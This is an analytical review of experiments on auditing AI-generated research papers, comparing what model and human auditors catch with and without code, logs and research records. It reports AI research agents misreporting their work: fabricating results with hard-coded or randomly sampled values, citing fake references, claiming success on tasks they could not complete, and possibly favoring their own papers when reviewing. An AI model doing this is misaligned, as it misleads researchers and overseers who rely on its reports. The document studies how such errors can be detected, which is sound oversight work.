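According to the preprint, the logs make post-hoc selection evident because they contain the full range of outcomes, and access to the code "substantially improves the auditor's ability to detect issues such as data leakage". Both explanations are plausible given where the evidence lies, but the experiment can't confirm either, because the auditor received the code and logs together or not at all.

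Let *C* be the gain in accuracy from adding only the code, *L* the gain from adding only the logs, and *I* the interaction, meaning whatever the two together add or lose beyond the sum of their separate gains. The experiment measured only the total:

gain = *C* + *L* + *I*

The total for leakage is 34.5 points, which different combinations of *C*, *L* and *I* could produce. The code alone could give all 34.5 points and the logs nothing, in which case *I* is zero. Or either might be enough by itself, so that *C* and *L* are both 34.5 and *I* is −34.5 because the code and logs reveal the same thing. This overlap is a realistic possibility, since the team altered the logs to match the leak it had planted in the code. *I* could also be positive, for instance if the auditor needed the code to understand what a number in the log measured.

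The journal version still has only the two arms. In it, Luo and colleagues repeat that logs let an auditor reconstruct the course of the research and that code provides a blueprint of its logic, but they omit the earlier sentence about code substantially improving the detection of leakage.

*FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a mismatch between the described method and the code from a mismatch between the reported results and those obtained by running the code. An auditor can find the first kind by reading the paper and code, but finding the second requires either a trustworthy record of the original run or a new run. The prompts in the Carnegie Mellon experiment supplied the code as text and did not tell the auditor to run it, so the auditor had to rely on the logs to check the results.

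*FabScore* uses a coding agent that reads and runs a paper's code. It treats each numerical result and figure label as a separate claim and sorts the claims into six categories, which cover fabricated, reproducible and unverifiable outcomes. Across 144 papers, it classed 21.2% of claims as fabricated. Human checkers found that 98.6% of its fabrication verdicts were correct, but this figure doesn't measure how many fabrications it missed. The result suggests that an auditor who can run the code can detect many fabrications without logs. However, rerunning the final script would not reveal post-hoc selection, because it reproduces only the attempt that was selected.

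Agents4Science was a venue for papers with AI systems as authors and reviewers. Its *Code Audit Report* covers one submission, for which the auditor had code but no record of results. The auditor could see from the code that a language model generated all the data. That may have been part of the project's declared method, since the project involved generated papers, so the auditor would need the paper to judge whether it was a flaw. The auditor could not verify the submission's reported acceptance rates, such as 67.0% and 82.0%, because the files included no raw outputs and no history of when the experiments ran.

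In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes a much larger project in which agents reviewed one another's studies over twelve weeks, and calls them reliable checkers when they run the code. The agents also kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them, so they could check a number by rerunning the experiment or by tracing the number to the original output.

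Separating the effect of the code from that of the logs in the Carnegie Mellon experiment would take two more audits of each project, one with the paper and code and one with the paper and logs. For the preprint's 800 projects, that means 1,600 more verdicts from an inexpensive model. If the evidence is where the auditor is prompted to look, the code alone should provide most of the gain in detecting leakage, and the logs alone should provide most of the gain in detecting post-hoc selection. Metric misuse is harder to predict, because a log that prints both measures could make the code unnecessary.

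## How well can a model check a report's claims with and without the research record?

In a 2026 experiment, a language model found nearly all the altered claims from a research report when it could consult the research record (the artifacts from the run), but few when it could not. Queen and colleagues altered half of the claims they took from reports by three AI scientist systems, including their own DiscoveryAgent. On DiscoveryAgent's claims, the strongest auditor had a mean F1 score of 0.965 with the record and 0.268 without it.

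Here the auditor has to decide whether a report describes the research accurately, rather than whether the research contains a particular flaw, as in the Carnegie Mellon experiment. It can do this by finding the evidence behind each claim and checking the claim against it.

### Fifty claims from each report

All three reports concern StarEmbed, a collection of about 40,000 light curves, which show how a star's brightness changes over time. The task was to build a classifier that sorts the stars into seven types. DiscoveryAgent worked on it for four rounds, with 38 queries in all. Kosmos is an AI scientist system that splits a research goal into parallel investigations and merges the findings. The third system was a general coding agent that received a starting prompt and then a fixed number of prompts to continue.

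The team extracted 50 claims from each final report and made five versions of each list, altering a different random selection of 25 claims in each. Some of the eight types of alteration changed a number or a sample size, or inflated an effect. Others misstated the method, the validation procedure or the statistical significance. The last two removed a limitation or reframed a finding.

Claude models inserted the alterations, so the team used auditors from another model family, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, in three sizes called Sol, Terra and Luna. Each auditor worked as an agent in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and could search and read the files but not change them or go online. Every audit started in a fresh environment.

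The auditor labeled each claim "supported", "misrepresented" or "uncertain", and only "misrepresented" counted as a detection. A simple program scored the results. In the control condition, the auditor received the same altered report without the record.

### Why the scores without the record are so low

Without the research record, the largest auditor, Sol, had F1 scores of 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. All three are far below the 0.667 it would get by flagging every claim.

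This can happen because the scoring counts an altered claim as missed when the auditor labels it "uncertain", even though an auditor who can't check a claim has good reason to choose that label. An auditor who answered "uncertain" to all 50 claims would score 0.

The scores also allow an estimate of how many altered claims the auditor caught. Each list contains 25 of them, so

F1 = 2 × hits / (hits + false alarms + 25)

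where a hit is an altered claim that the auditor flags and a false alarm is an unaltered one. The number of hits depends on how accurate the flags were, so the table gives two limiting cases.

| Report by | F1 without the record | Hits out of 25 if every flag was right | Hits out of 25 if the flags were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent | 0.268 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Kosmos | 0.135 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
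| Coding agent | 0.315 | 4.7 | 5.7 |

These figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over several audits, but the auditor evidently caught only about two to six of the 25 altered claims, whichever report it read. The F1 score doesn't indicate whether it caught them through insight or luck, since both cases in the table produce the same score.

With the record, an F1 of 0.965 on DiscoveryAgent's claims means about two mistakes per list of 50. If "uncertain" counts as not flagging a claim, accuracy rose from between 50% and 58% to about 96%. That gain of roughly 39 to 47 percentage points is smaller than the change in F1 but larger than the gains of 23 and 28 points in the two versions of the Carnegie Mellon study.

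The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the larger gain to any one cause. Sol is a much newer model than the auditor that Luo and colleagues used, and it could search the files itself. Its task was probably also easier, because comparing a number with its source takes less judgment than recognizing poorly chosen benchmarks.

With the record, Kosmos and the coding agent scored lower than DiscoveryAgent, according to the main text of the DiscoveryAgent paper, which plots their scores in a chart but doesn't give exact numbers. The paper also reports that removing the record made the audits less accurate for all three systems.

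Other auditors instead flag too much when they lack evidence. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the runs of a simulated customer-support agent. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged, so a judge that saw only the customer's request and the reply could not detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, and it flagged the same replies just as often when they came from clean runs. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

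Mohammadi recommends comparing the faulty runs with the clean runs they came from and reporting the gap between the true and false positive rates. The DiscoveryAgent data would allow a similar calculation because the five versions draw on the same 50 claims, about 47 of which should appear altered in some versions and unaltered in others. Unlike the F1 scores, the gap would show how much an auditor can learn from the report alone.

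### Alterations that auditors missed even with the record

Queen and colleagues describe four alterations that Sol sometimes or always missed in the records of the other two systems.

| System | Alteration | Audits that caught it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | i-band coverage raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | In an output that the dataset summary pointed to |
| Kosmos | Confusion rate between two rare classes cut from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | In notebook output, outside the main results table |
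| Coding agent | Warning about reused validation data deleted | 0 of 3 | Spread over separate experiments |
| Coding agent | F1 scores for rare classes inflated | 7 of 9 | In summaries that mixed results from different model versions |

The i-band is one of three color filters the telescope used to measure the stars, and not every star has measurements in all three. An auditor checking the i-band coverage would naturally open the dataset summary, but it only referred to another file, which the auditor had to open to find the true figure.

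The confusion rate measures how often the classifier mistakes one rare type of star for another. An auditor who read only the main results table would have found nothing to contradict the altered figure of 34%. The correct value was in the output of a notebook, a file that combines code with the results of running it.

The inflated scores for rare classes posed a different problem because the coding agent had trained several versions of its model and mixed their results together in its summaries. An auditor could easily find a score for the right class but then had to work out which version of the model it came from.

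The deleted warning was the hardest to catch. In the original report, it stated that the coding agent had used the same validation data to choose its model and to evaluate it, which tends to make the final score too high. Queen and colleagues blame the misses on the record's layout, since no single file linked the experiments that revealed the reuse.

That is probably only part of the explanation. After the deletion, the auditor had no false number to look up. The auditor had to notice that something was missing and decide that the omission was misleading, which would be hard even in a tidy archive.

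*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a structured format for research records, with explicit references between their parts, and tests a Claude-based auditor on records with known defects. The auditor caught all 23 fabricated claims but only 22% of "orphan experiments", presumably experiments that no claim refers to. This structure seems to help an auditor check what a report contains more than it helps the auditor notice omissions.

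### Was it the organization of the record?

Queen and colleagues conclude that auditors did best with DiscoveryAgent's record because its evidence was easier to find and connect to the claims. DiscoveryAgent saved a readable account of every query and its result, and a report for each round. Kosmos supplied 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and output files. The coding agent left a single working directory with its logs, code, data and figures.

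The missed cases make this plausible, but the team selected them because they were failures and worked out the reasons afterward. The three records also differ in content. A memory process in DiscoveryAgent merges each round's findings into a running summary and is meant to keep every data point, so many of the original claims probably appear in the record in almost the same words. An auditor could then catch an altered claim by comparing two sentences, without opening any code.

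If DiscoveryAgent misreads its own output and writes the wrong number in a query report, the final report may repeat it. An auditor who compares only the two reports would then find that they agree. The experiment doesn't test for this kind of error, because the team altered the claims after the research had finished.

A direct test of how organization affects auditing would arrange the evidence from one run in several ways, keeping the claims and alterations the same. It could also measure the auditor's effort. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) defines a research agent as auditable only if checking its claims takes far less effort than producing them. Under that definition, a system fails if reviewers have to reconstruct its reasoning from logs by hand, even if they get the right answer. The main text of the DiscoveryAgent paper reports the audits' accuracy but not how many files the auditors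 opened or how long they took.

### Smaller auditors and harder alterations

The smaller models Terra and Luna scored almost as well as Sol on DiscoveryAgent's record, but fell further behind on the records of Kosmos and the coding agent. If this is because DiscoveryAgent's record is better organized, a well-organized record would let cheaper models do much of the auditing.

Queen and colleagues also checked whether the alterations to DiscoveryAgent's claims were easier to spot. They had other language models rate the difficulty of each alteration without knowing which system it came from. The mix of difficulty differed between systems, but auditors still caught a larger share of DiscoveryAgent's altered claims at the difficulty levels the systems had in common, and after a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The team reports that the advantage also holds after controlling for the type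 of alteration. The main text doesn't give detection rates for the eight types, so readers can't tell from it whether deleted limitations were generally harder to catch than changed numbers.

The choice of auditor matters in other experiments too. Chen, Zhao and colleagues ran their fabrication checker, *FabScore*, with two coding agents on the same 30 papers, and human experts reviewed what each agent flagged.

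| Coding agent | Fabrications flagged | Confirmed by experts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 144 | 142 | 98.6% |
| Codex | 337 | 270 | 80.1% |

Claude Code was almost always right when it flagged something, but Codex found nearly twice as many confirmed fabrications. If the two agents divided the papers into claims the same way, Claude Code missed at least 128 fabrications, and its true positive rate was at most 53%. Both agents had the paper and the code, so how much an auditor finds depends on more than access to them.

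### One task and one team

Queen and colleagues built DiscoveryAgent and also designed the test on which it did best, which is a good reason for caution about the ranking of the three systems. They held the auditor's reasoning effort, tools and answer format constant, but they don't say in the main text whether the instructions explained each record's layout equally well.

This concern applies less to the comparison with and without the record. Within each system, the report, the alterations and the auditor stayed the same, and the scores fell for the two outside systems as well as for DiscoveryAgent.

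All the claims come from three reports on one astronomy task. The counts in the missed cases are all multiples of three, which suggests that Sol audited each version three times, for 15 audits per system. Those audits reused the same 50 claims and the same record, so they can show how much the score varies with the choice of altered claims, but not how much it would vary across research projects.

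The test also measures only whether a claim matches the record. In one round of another DiscoveryAgent project, on the genetics of immune cells, the system needed to identify paralogs, genes that arose when an ancestral gene was duplicated. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as one family. This made no biological sense and undermined the round's conclusion. Yet every claim in a report that accurately described this analysis would be supported, and an auditor who marked them all that way would get a perfect score. A later audit found the mistake only because it examined the method itself.

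### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

An invented number such as 58.7% may not appear in the record, or at least not near the relevant result. Errors that AI scientist systems make on their own are often harder to recognize. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, labeled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run.

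The papers came from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark that appears to be the study of 135 AI-written papers described in the EconoTimes article. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that most of the integrity failures were mismatches between the paper and the work behind it. The criteria for overt cheating, such as hard-coded results or leaked test data, almost never applied.

An automatic check that looks for a reported number anywhere in the files wrongly accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers in their data. They therefore built a rule-based checker that also examines the context around a number, to see whether that context identifies the right result. Human annotators agreed with the checker on 78 of the 85 claims it certified.

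The checker certified only 23% of the claims it evaluated. Annotators judged most of the rest to be traceable, so a failure to certify is poor evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence accepted more of the traceable claims, but also about three times as many misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using the checker and the language model together.

Misattribution also made the coding agent's inflated scores difficult to check, because its summaries contained similar numbers from several versions of the model. None of the eight types of alteration specifically replaces a true value with a real value from the wrong version. If the team had included such swaps, the auditors might have missed more of the altered values.

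The fabrications that Chen and colleagues found suggest another difference between planted and natural errors. Only 206 of the 1,479 fabricated claims, about one in seven, reported a result that was itself wrong. In most of those cases the number contradicted the stored logs or other files, much like an altered number in the DiscoveryAgent test. Far more, 1,174, described an experiment that the code did not carry out as stated, often because it used simulated or hard-coded values. An auditor has to understand the code to catch these. Checking a method misstatement in the DiscoveryAgent test is similar, but if the system recorded its work carefully, the auditor may find the answer in plain prose.

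Experimenters can also study misreporting without altering any reports. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks that they could not complete as instructed, for example because a required file was unavailable. Any report that claimed success was therefore false, and the agents had produced the error themselves. Including tasks that the agents could complete, there were 3,210 runs, of which 940 had a misleading report. The tasks were general and did not involve writing papers, but the same method could be used to test audits of AI-generated research on known errors that agents made themselves.

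### Other comparisons with model auditors

Few experiments have given the same model the same machine-written papers with and without their artifacts. Chen and colleagues come close. In their comparison, AI reviewers working mainly from the text of Agents4Science papers missed more than 85% of the fabrications that a code-reading checker had found. This is consistent with a large benefit from access to the artifacts, but the reviewers and the checker were different systems, and the reviewers had to assess each paper as a whole while the checker looked for fabrications. The comparison also favors the checker because it leaves out any fabrications the checker missed.

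Comparing figures from separate benchmarks doesn't measure what access to code adds, because the papers and the errors are different. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, no model found more than 21.1% of the serious errors in a set of manuscripts, while the best models found 46.7% of real discrepancies between papers and their code, a difference of about 26 points.

*VeriLoop* (2026) compares two ways of auditing with the files available. On 16 saved research projects, simple automatic checks caught five of seven defects at no cost. One check flags results reported as positive when the log shows a negative value, and another flags numbers that don't appear in the log file the paper cites for them. A Codex agent that could read the files caught all seven defects and correctly passed the nine clean projects. Seven defects are too few to rank the methods reliably, and because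 *VeriLoop* did not also audit the papers alone, we can't tell how many of the seven were visible in the text.

In August 2026, *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* still listed reviewing AI-generated manuscripts with and without traces as a future test. It suggests measuring how long reviewers take to find unsupported claims, how much they agree on what caused a failure, and how often they have to reconstruct information missing from the trace.

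## Do human reviewers find more errors when they can consult the research record?

In an experiment by Queen and colleagues, people who had the full research record and an AI assistant each found an average of 3.50 of 36 planted errors, compared with 0.25 for people who had only the paper and its code. But the experiment had only eight participants and one paper, and because the same people received both the record and the assistant, it can't show how much each contributed.

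### One paper with 36 planted errors

The paper came from a project in which DiscoveryAgent tried, without human steering, to predict how mutations affect a protein's function. The team had audit agents write up the project as it stood after five rounds, in the style of an academic paper. An audit agent is a language model that can search a project's saved record and answer questions about it. The same kind of agent later helped one group of participants look for the errors.

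Language models proposed 25 errors for the paper and rated each as easy, medium or hard to find. The team did this three times, which gave 75 errors, and then dropped the easy ones because most were large changes that a reader would quickly notice. They reviewed the rest by hand and removed duplicates and errors that were almost impossible to find in the time allowed, such as a small change to a number that stayed within its error bars. A language model wrote the remaining 36 errors into the paper. These errors misrepresented results in the code, the agents' logs or both, so some may have been impossible to check from the code alone.

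Removing the easy errors makes the ratio between the groups' averages look larger. If the team had left ten easy errors in and every participant had caught five of them, the averages would have been 8.50 and 5.25. The ratio would have been 1.6 instead of 14, although the difference would still have been 3.25 errors per person.

The team recruited eight machine-learning researchers and randomly assigned four to a code group and four to an audit group. Everyone received the same paper and code. The code group could use keyword search but not chatbots, coding agents or AI-enabled editors. The audit group also received DiscoveryAgent's checkpoints and an audit agent, which could read and search the files but not change them or rerun the research.

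Participants had one hour, which they timed themselves. They looked for errors as they would in a conference review and described each error, where it was and why it was an error.

GPT-5.6 Sol then compared their 54 findings with the list of planted errors, without being shown which group each finding came from. A finding counted as a match only if it identified the specific claim that had been changed. The team ran the comparison five times and got the same result each time for 53 of the 54 findings. The team settled two doubtful findings by hand.

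Applying the same matching rule to every participant can still favor one group. An audit agent can cite the exact claim and the file that contradicts it, so a participant who reused the agent's wording would satisfy the rule more easily than one who described the same problem loosely.

### Where "14x" and "nine times" come from

| Measure | Code group | Audit group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 | 1.6 |
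| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 (4.8%) | 14 of 33 (42.4%) | 8.9 |
| Distinct planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 | 14 |
| Share of the 36 errors found per person | 0.7% | 9.7% | 14 |

The abstract of the DiscoveryAgent paper reports "14x more valid errors" for the audit group, which is the ratio of planted errors found. The introduction compares the share of findings that matched a planted error, which was about 8.9 times as high in the audit group. The two figures differ because the audit group also reported 1.57 times as many findings (1.57 × 8.9 ≈ 14).

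The ratio of 14 depends on a single match, because one person in the code group found one planted error and the other three found none. If the group had found one more, the ratio would have been 7.

Even the audit group missed about nine-tenths of the errors, partly because participants wrote down so few findings. They averaged 8.25 each, so even if every finding had matched a different error, the average participant would have found only 23% of the errors. The group's four members together found at most 14 of the 36 errors, and fewer if any two of them found the same one.

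The model auditor in the team's automated experiment did far better than the human participants, but it had a list of claims to judge one by one. The participants had a whole paper and had to decide which statements to check.

"Valid errors" is also a misleading name, because the team counted only findings that matched a planted error, and a finding could be valid without matching one. Of the 54 findings, 39 matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real flaws in the machine-written paper, while others may have been mistakes or matters of opinion. The main text doesn't report how many were correct, and no participant reviewed a version without planted errors, so the experiment gives no false positive rate.

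That rate matters because AI assistants also raise false alarms. In *YouRA* (2026), which presents another AI scientist system, human checkers upheld 203 of 270 automated hallucination flags, or 75%. They upheld 90% of the flags for invented methods but only 52% of those for nonexistent citations. One DiscoveryAgent participant did catch a false alarm. The audit agent withdrew its claim of a statistical inconsistency after the participant pointed to a figure showing that the numbers measured different things.

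### How much can eight people show?

A permutation test suits an experiment this small. If the extra material made no difference, each person would have found the same number of errors in either group, and any difference between the groups would come from the random split. Eight people can be split into two labeled groups of four in 70 ways. The p value is the share of those splits that give a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. The smallest possible p value is 2/70, or about 0.029, which occurs when only the actual split and the same split with the labels swapped give a difference that large.

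Whether the experiment reached that minimum depends on how the 14 errors were distributed within the audit group. Queen and colleagues plot each person's score but give only the averages in the text. The scores in the code group must have been 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the possible p values are easy to work out:

| Lowest score in the audit group | Two-sided p value |
|---|---|
| Everyone found at least two errors | 2/70 = 0.029 |
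| One person found one, the others at least two | 4/70 = 0.057 |
| One person found none, the others at least two | 10/70 = 0.143 |

Findings by the same person aren't independent, and one unusually good reviewer could account for many of the 14 matches. Fisher's exact test on 14 of 33 against 1 of 21 gives a p value of about 0.004, but it makes the evidence look stronger than it is because it treats the 54 findings as separate cases.

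The team reports no significance test for this comparison in the main text and calls the study preliminary. With six people per group, the smallest possible p value would have been 2/924, or about 0.002. The study also used only one paper, which more participants would not have fixed, since errors in another project might be much easier or harder to trace.

### The record and the assistant came together

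The two groups differed in both their access to the checkpoints and their access to AI. The experiment covered only two of six possible combinations:

| Material | No AI tools | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Not tested | Not tested |
| Paper and code | Code group | Not tested |
| Paper, code and checkpoints | Not tested | Audit group |

The most useful addition would be a group with the paper, the code and an AI assistant but no checkpoints. If it did as well as the audit group, the checkpoints would have added little. Another useful test would give the audit agent the paper and record without a human partner. The participants may have improved the agent's work by asking good questions and rejecting false alarms, or they may have slowed it down.

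In one example from the DiscoveryAgent paper, a participant asked the agent to audit a paper's methods, and it found that the paper misstated the numerical precision used in the code. The research record confirmed this, but an assistant with only the code might have found the same discrepancy.

In the other example, the flaw was real. DiscoveryAgent had used saved predictions about the effects of mutations, and an audit agent traced them to a download of test data that the system was supposed to avoid. The agent also identified the round when the download happened, so the team could return to an earlier checkpoint and rerun the later work with tighter controls. The saved history was useful because the final code alone might not have shown when the data arrived.

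AI tools can find many planted errors without the research record. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The worst system caught 30 errors and the best caught 71. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions of information. Litvak didn't measure false positives, and the papers were not AI-generated. Still, an assistant that read only the text might have given the audit group much of its advantage.

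*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a much larger experiment. In it, 288 researchers in 103 randomly assigned teams tried to reproduce published social science results and find coding errors. Teams that worked with ChatGPT reproduced 91% of the results, while teams without AI reproduced 94% and found significantly more major coding errors. An AI assistant therefore doesn't always help people find errors in code, although ChatGPT was a general-purpose assistant and the DiscoveryAgent tool came with an indexed record.

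*Self-Regression-Test* (2026) varied the evidence available to reviewers without also giving them an assistant. Its 18 participants, all software-engineering graduate students, judged whether updates to AI agents had preserved the agents' earlier behavior. Each student judged 60 cases, for 1,080 judgments in all, and the correct answers were balanced. When they had test results, the students accepted fewer harmful updates and rejected fewer sound ones. The gap between their confidence and their error rate also shrank from 19 percentage points to 8. However, the students did not have to find errors in a paper.

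### Do people read the code they are given?

The code group found an average of 0.25 errors per person, so the code could have added at most a quarter of an error each, even if people with only the paper had found none. The team chose errors that were hard to spot, so the code might help more with others.

Lack of time is a likely explanation. Queen and colleagues say that scientists overseeing a long autonomous project may face tens of thousands of lines of generated code. To read 20,000 lines in one hour, a reviewer would have to read more than five lines a second, with no time left for the paper itself.

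In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists judged reviews of 82 human-written papers. Source code accompanied 74% of the papers. The median was 18 code files per paper, and one paper had 8,285.

The scientists could add comments to their ratings, and 28 of those comments praised AI reviewers for inspecting the code. In some cases the AI reviewers had found bugs, data leakage or differences between the described method and the code.

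One of these comments concerned a paper on calculating the quantum states of electrons in solids. The paper's text and algorithm gave inconsistent versions of the central formula. An AI reviewer found that the code allowed two different calculations and pointed out that readers couldn't tell which one the researchers had used. No other reviewer on the panel had checked this. The scientist who assessed the review was impressed, and admitted to not reading code regularly because "it would consume a substantial amount of time".

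That is one person's account, and the 28 comments don't measure how often human reviewers open code. The comparison also favors the AI reviewers on this point, because their software gave them direct access to the files and tools for reading them. Even so, in 37 comments, scientists complained that an AI reviewer had called something missing when it was in the paper. The study's team attributes these mistakes to the difficulty of keeping track of many files.

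In *A survey of researchers' code sharing and code reuse practices*, about three-quarters of roughly 190 respondents said they looked at the code behind papers at least occasionally. Only 39% did so frequently or very frequently, and 6% never did. The respondents answered as readers, who may open code to reuse it, whereas reviewers have to check someone else's results, usually by a deadline.

Chen (2026), in *Review the Code, Not the Story*, proposes that conferences run the submitted code themselves and have an AI system write a report linking each claim to its evidence. Human reviewers would read that report and make the decision. The proposal has no supporting data yet, and testing it would raise the same problem as the DiscoveryAgent study, because reviewers would receive new evidence and AI help at the same time.

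### No human comparison with the paper alone

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how many more errors people find in AI-generated papers when they have the code and logs than when they have only the manuscript. Luo and colleagues included a manuscript-only condition, but their auditor was a model. The DiscoveryAgent study used human auditors, but all of them had at least the code.

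Several other projects come close to a controlled comparison of reviewers with and without the research record. In *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), workshop reviewers read three generated papers, and the system's developers separately inspected the code and experiments and found further limitations. The developers knew the system and had a different task from the reviewers, so the extra problems they found can't be attributed to access alone. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), two people audited five finished machine-written papers for errors that had survived automatic checks. In the ResearchArena study, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), researchers checked generated papers against their files, but there was no matched group of people who saw only the papers.

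The largest human audit is in *FARS* (2026), whose fully automated system produced 166 machine-learning papers. Fifty-five volunteers wrote 282 usable reviews covering 140 of them. Every reviewer had the code, logs and raw outputs and was told to check the paper's claims against them. Reviewers recorded an integrity violation in 47 reviews (16.7%), covering 39 of the 140 papers (27.9%).

The FARS team argues that these checks caught errors that a text-only review would miss. This is plausible for some errors, because many invented methods or baselines (described in 22 reviews) and fabricated results (21 reviews) are hard to confirm without the files. But reviewers also described internal contradictions in 37 reviews, such as different numbers in the abstract and a table, and a careful reader can find those in the paper itself. Only a comparison group of reviewers without the files could show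 how many of the 39 papers would have been flagged anyway.

In an older trial quoted by the economist Blattman, 607 reviewers for the British Medical Journal were given only the manuscripts of test papers, each with nine major planted errors. They found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29%, in the first paper. Both DiscoveryAgent groups found a much smaller share, but the errors in the older trial were flaws in study methods, such as biased randomization, which a trained reader can recognize from the text. The DiscoveryAgent errors were misstatements of what the code or logs contained.

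A European trial could provide better evidence on ordinary journal papers. *Testing Computational Reproducibility Review in Editorial Workflows of Academic Journals*, by Caquelin, Heyard and colleagues, describes a randomized comparison of standard peer review with and without an added check of whether the results can be reproduced. The researchers expect the check to reduce errors and encourage authors to share code. The trial covers journal submissions with openly available data, not papers by AI scientist systems.

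## Do review scores fall when reviewers can inspect the experiment files?

In Cornell's 2026 study of 117 machine-written papers, reviewers with access to the experiment files gave average scores 0.42 to 0.86 points lower, out of ten, than a reviewer with only the PDF. Because the reviewers were different, the drop can't be attributed to the files alone. It almost disappears when the strictest of the three reviewers with file access is excluded.

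### 117 papers and three rounds of review

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* introduces ResearchArena, a lightweight framework in which a general-purpose coding agent thinks of an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. The team tried it with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code. Each agent wrote 39 papers, three on each of 13 computer science topics such as compiler optimization and computer vision.

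The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a free online tool that takes a paper's PDF but not its code or logs, scored every paper first. Jiang and Ng explain in *Get detailed AI feedback on your research paper (free!)* that it searches for related work, rates the paper on seven qualities and combines the ratings into one score with a linear formula. They fitted the formula to human reviews of 150 submissions to the 2025 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

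All three agents then reviewed every paper, including their own, for a total of 351 reviews. They could read the files but not change them. Their instructions were to compare every number in the paper's tables with the saved results, check that the logs showed real training runs, and look up the references online.

Finally, two of the study's authors examined each paper, its files, and the earlier reviews. They judged integrity and left novelty to the automated reviewers.

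| Papers by | Stanford reviewer, PDF only | Three agents, with files | Change | Paper and files disagree | Fake references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | −0.85 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | −0.42 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | −0.86 | 77% | 72% |

The last two columns show the share of papers in which human inspection found each problem. A paper counts as disagreeing with its files if its reported results differ from the saved ones, or if it describes components or settings that the code lacks. A real publication cited with the wrong details can also count as a "fake" reference.

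One of Kimi Code's papers, on adapting image classifiers to new conditions, had a serious mismatch with its experiment files. Its code contained benchmark scores typed in by hand and generated the "measured" results by sampling random values around them. Several analyses in the paper had no code or logs. The paper's score fell from 4.40 to 2.67 when reviewers could inspect the files.

A Claude Code paper on compilers claimed to have tested 87 programs, but its files supported only 20. Its score fell only from 5.60 to 5.33 when reviewers could inspect the files. The reviewing agents could give only even scores, and anything below 6 meant rejection, so an average of 5.33 means that at least one agent gave the paper 6 or more. The instructions called for automatic rejection if the files didn't support the results, so that agent must have missed the problem or decided to overlook it.

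### More than access changed

The reviewer, the instructions, the scoring scale and the number of reviews per paper all changed along with access to the experiment files, so this was not a controlled comparison.

The change of scale could have lowered the scores by itself. The Stanford reviewer can give fractional scores such as 5.3, and it gave an average of 5.34 to 100 human-written papers that ICLR had rejected. The agents had to choose between 4, labeled "Below threshold, reject", and 6, for a marginal paper that needs revision. If they thought a paper was about as good as a typical ICLR reject, the obvious choice was 4. Even if the agents opened no files, that would lower the score by 1.3 points, more than any of the three average falls.

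The instructions also required the agents to search online at least five times before judging novelty, and to limit the novelty score to 4 if they found a very similar method. A reviewer with only the PDF could follow the same instructions, and might give lower scores as a result.

The published scores for individual papers suggest that the two reviews measured rather different things. At least 22 of the 117 papers scored higher from the agents with the files than from the Stanford reviewer, which saw only the PDFs. The correlation between the two scores is about 0.24 for Claude Code's papers, about 0.1 for Codex's and close to zero for Kimi Code's. The Kimi Code paper that the Stanford reviewer rated highest, at 5.30, received a 0 from all three agents, the score for trivial, wrong or fabricated work.

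To isolate the effect of file access, the same three agents could review the PDFs alone under the same instructions, minus the checks that need files. This would take another 351 reviews, which other researchers could run because the team has released the papers, files and reviews.

### One strict reviewer

The study's appendix breaks the average scores down by reviewer. The figures in brackets below are the differences from the Stanford reviewer's score.

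| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford reviewer, PDF only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Codex, with files | 2.9 (−2.6) | 3.9 (−1.0) | 1.9 (−2.3) |
| Claude Code, with files | 4.6 (−0.9) | 4.0 (−0.9) | 3.2 (−1.0) |
| Kimi Code, with files | 6.2 (+0.8) | 5.7 (+0.8) | 5.0 (+0.8) |

Kimi Code could inspect the experiment files but gave higher scores than the Stanford reviewer. The difference was the same for all three groups, although the share of papers with mismatches ranged from 5% to 77%. A lenient reviewer that judged only the manuscript could have produced the same scores.

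Claude Code marked all three groups of papers down by nearly the same amount. If we average only Claude Code's and Kimi Code's scores, the falls shrink to between 0.05 and 0.14 points. Codex's papers also lose their apparent advantage, because Codex was the only reviewer that marked them down much less than the other papers.

Codex rated its own papers a full point above Claude Code's, while the other two reviewers rated Codex's papers about half a point below Claude Code's. These averages are consistent with favoritism, but also with Codex having checked the files more carefully, since its own papers had by far the fewest mismatches.

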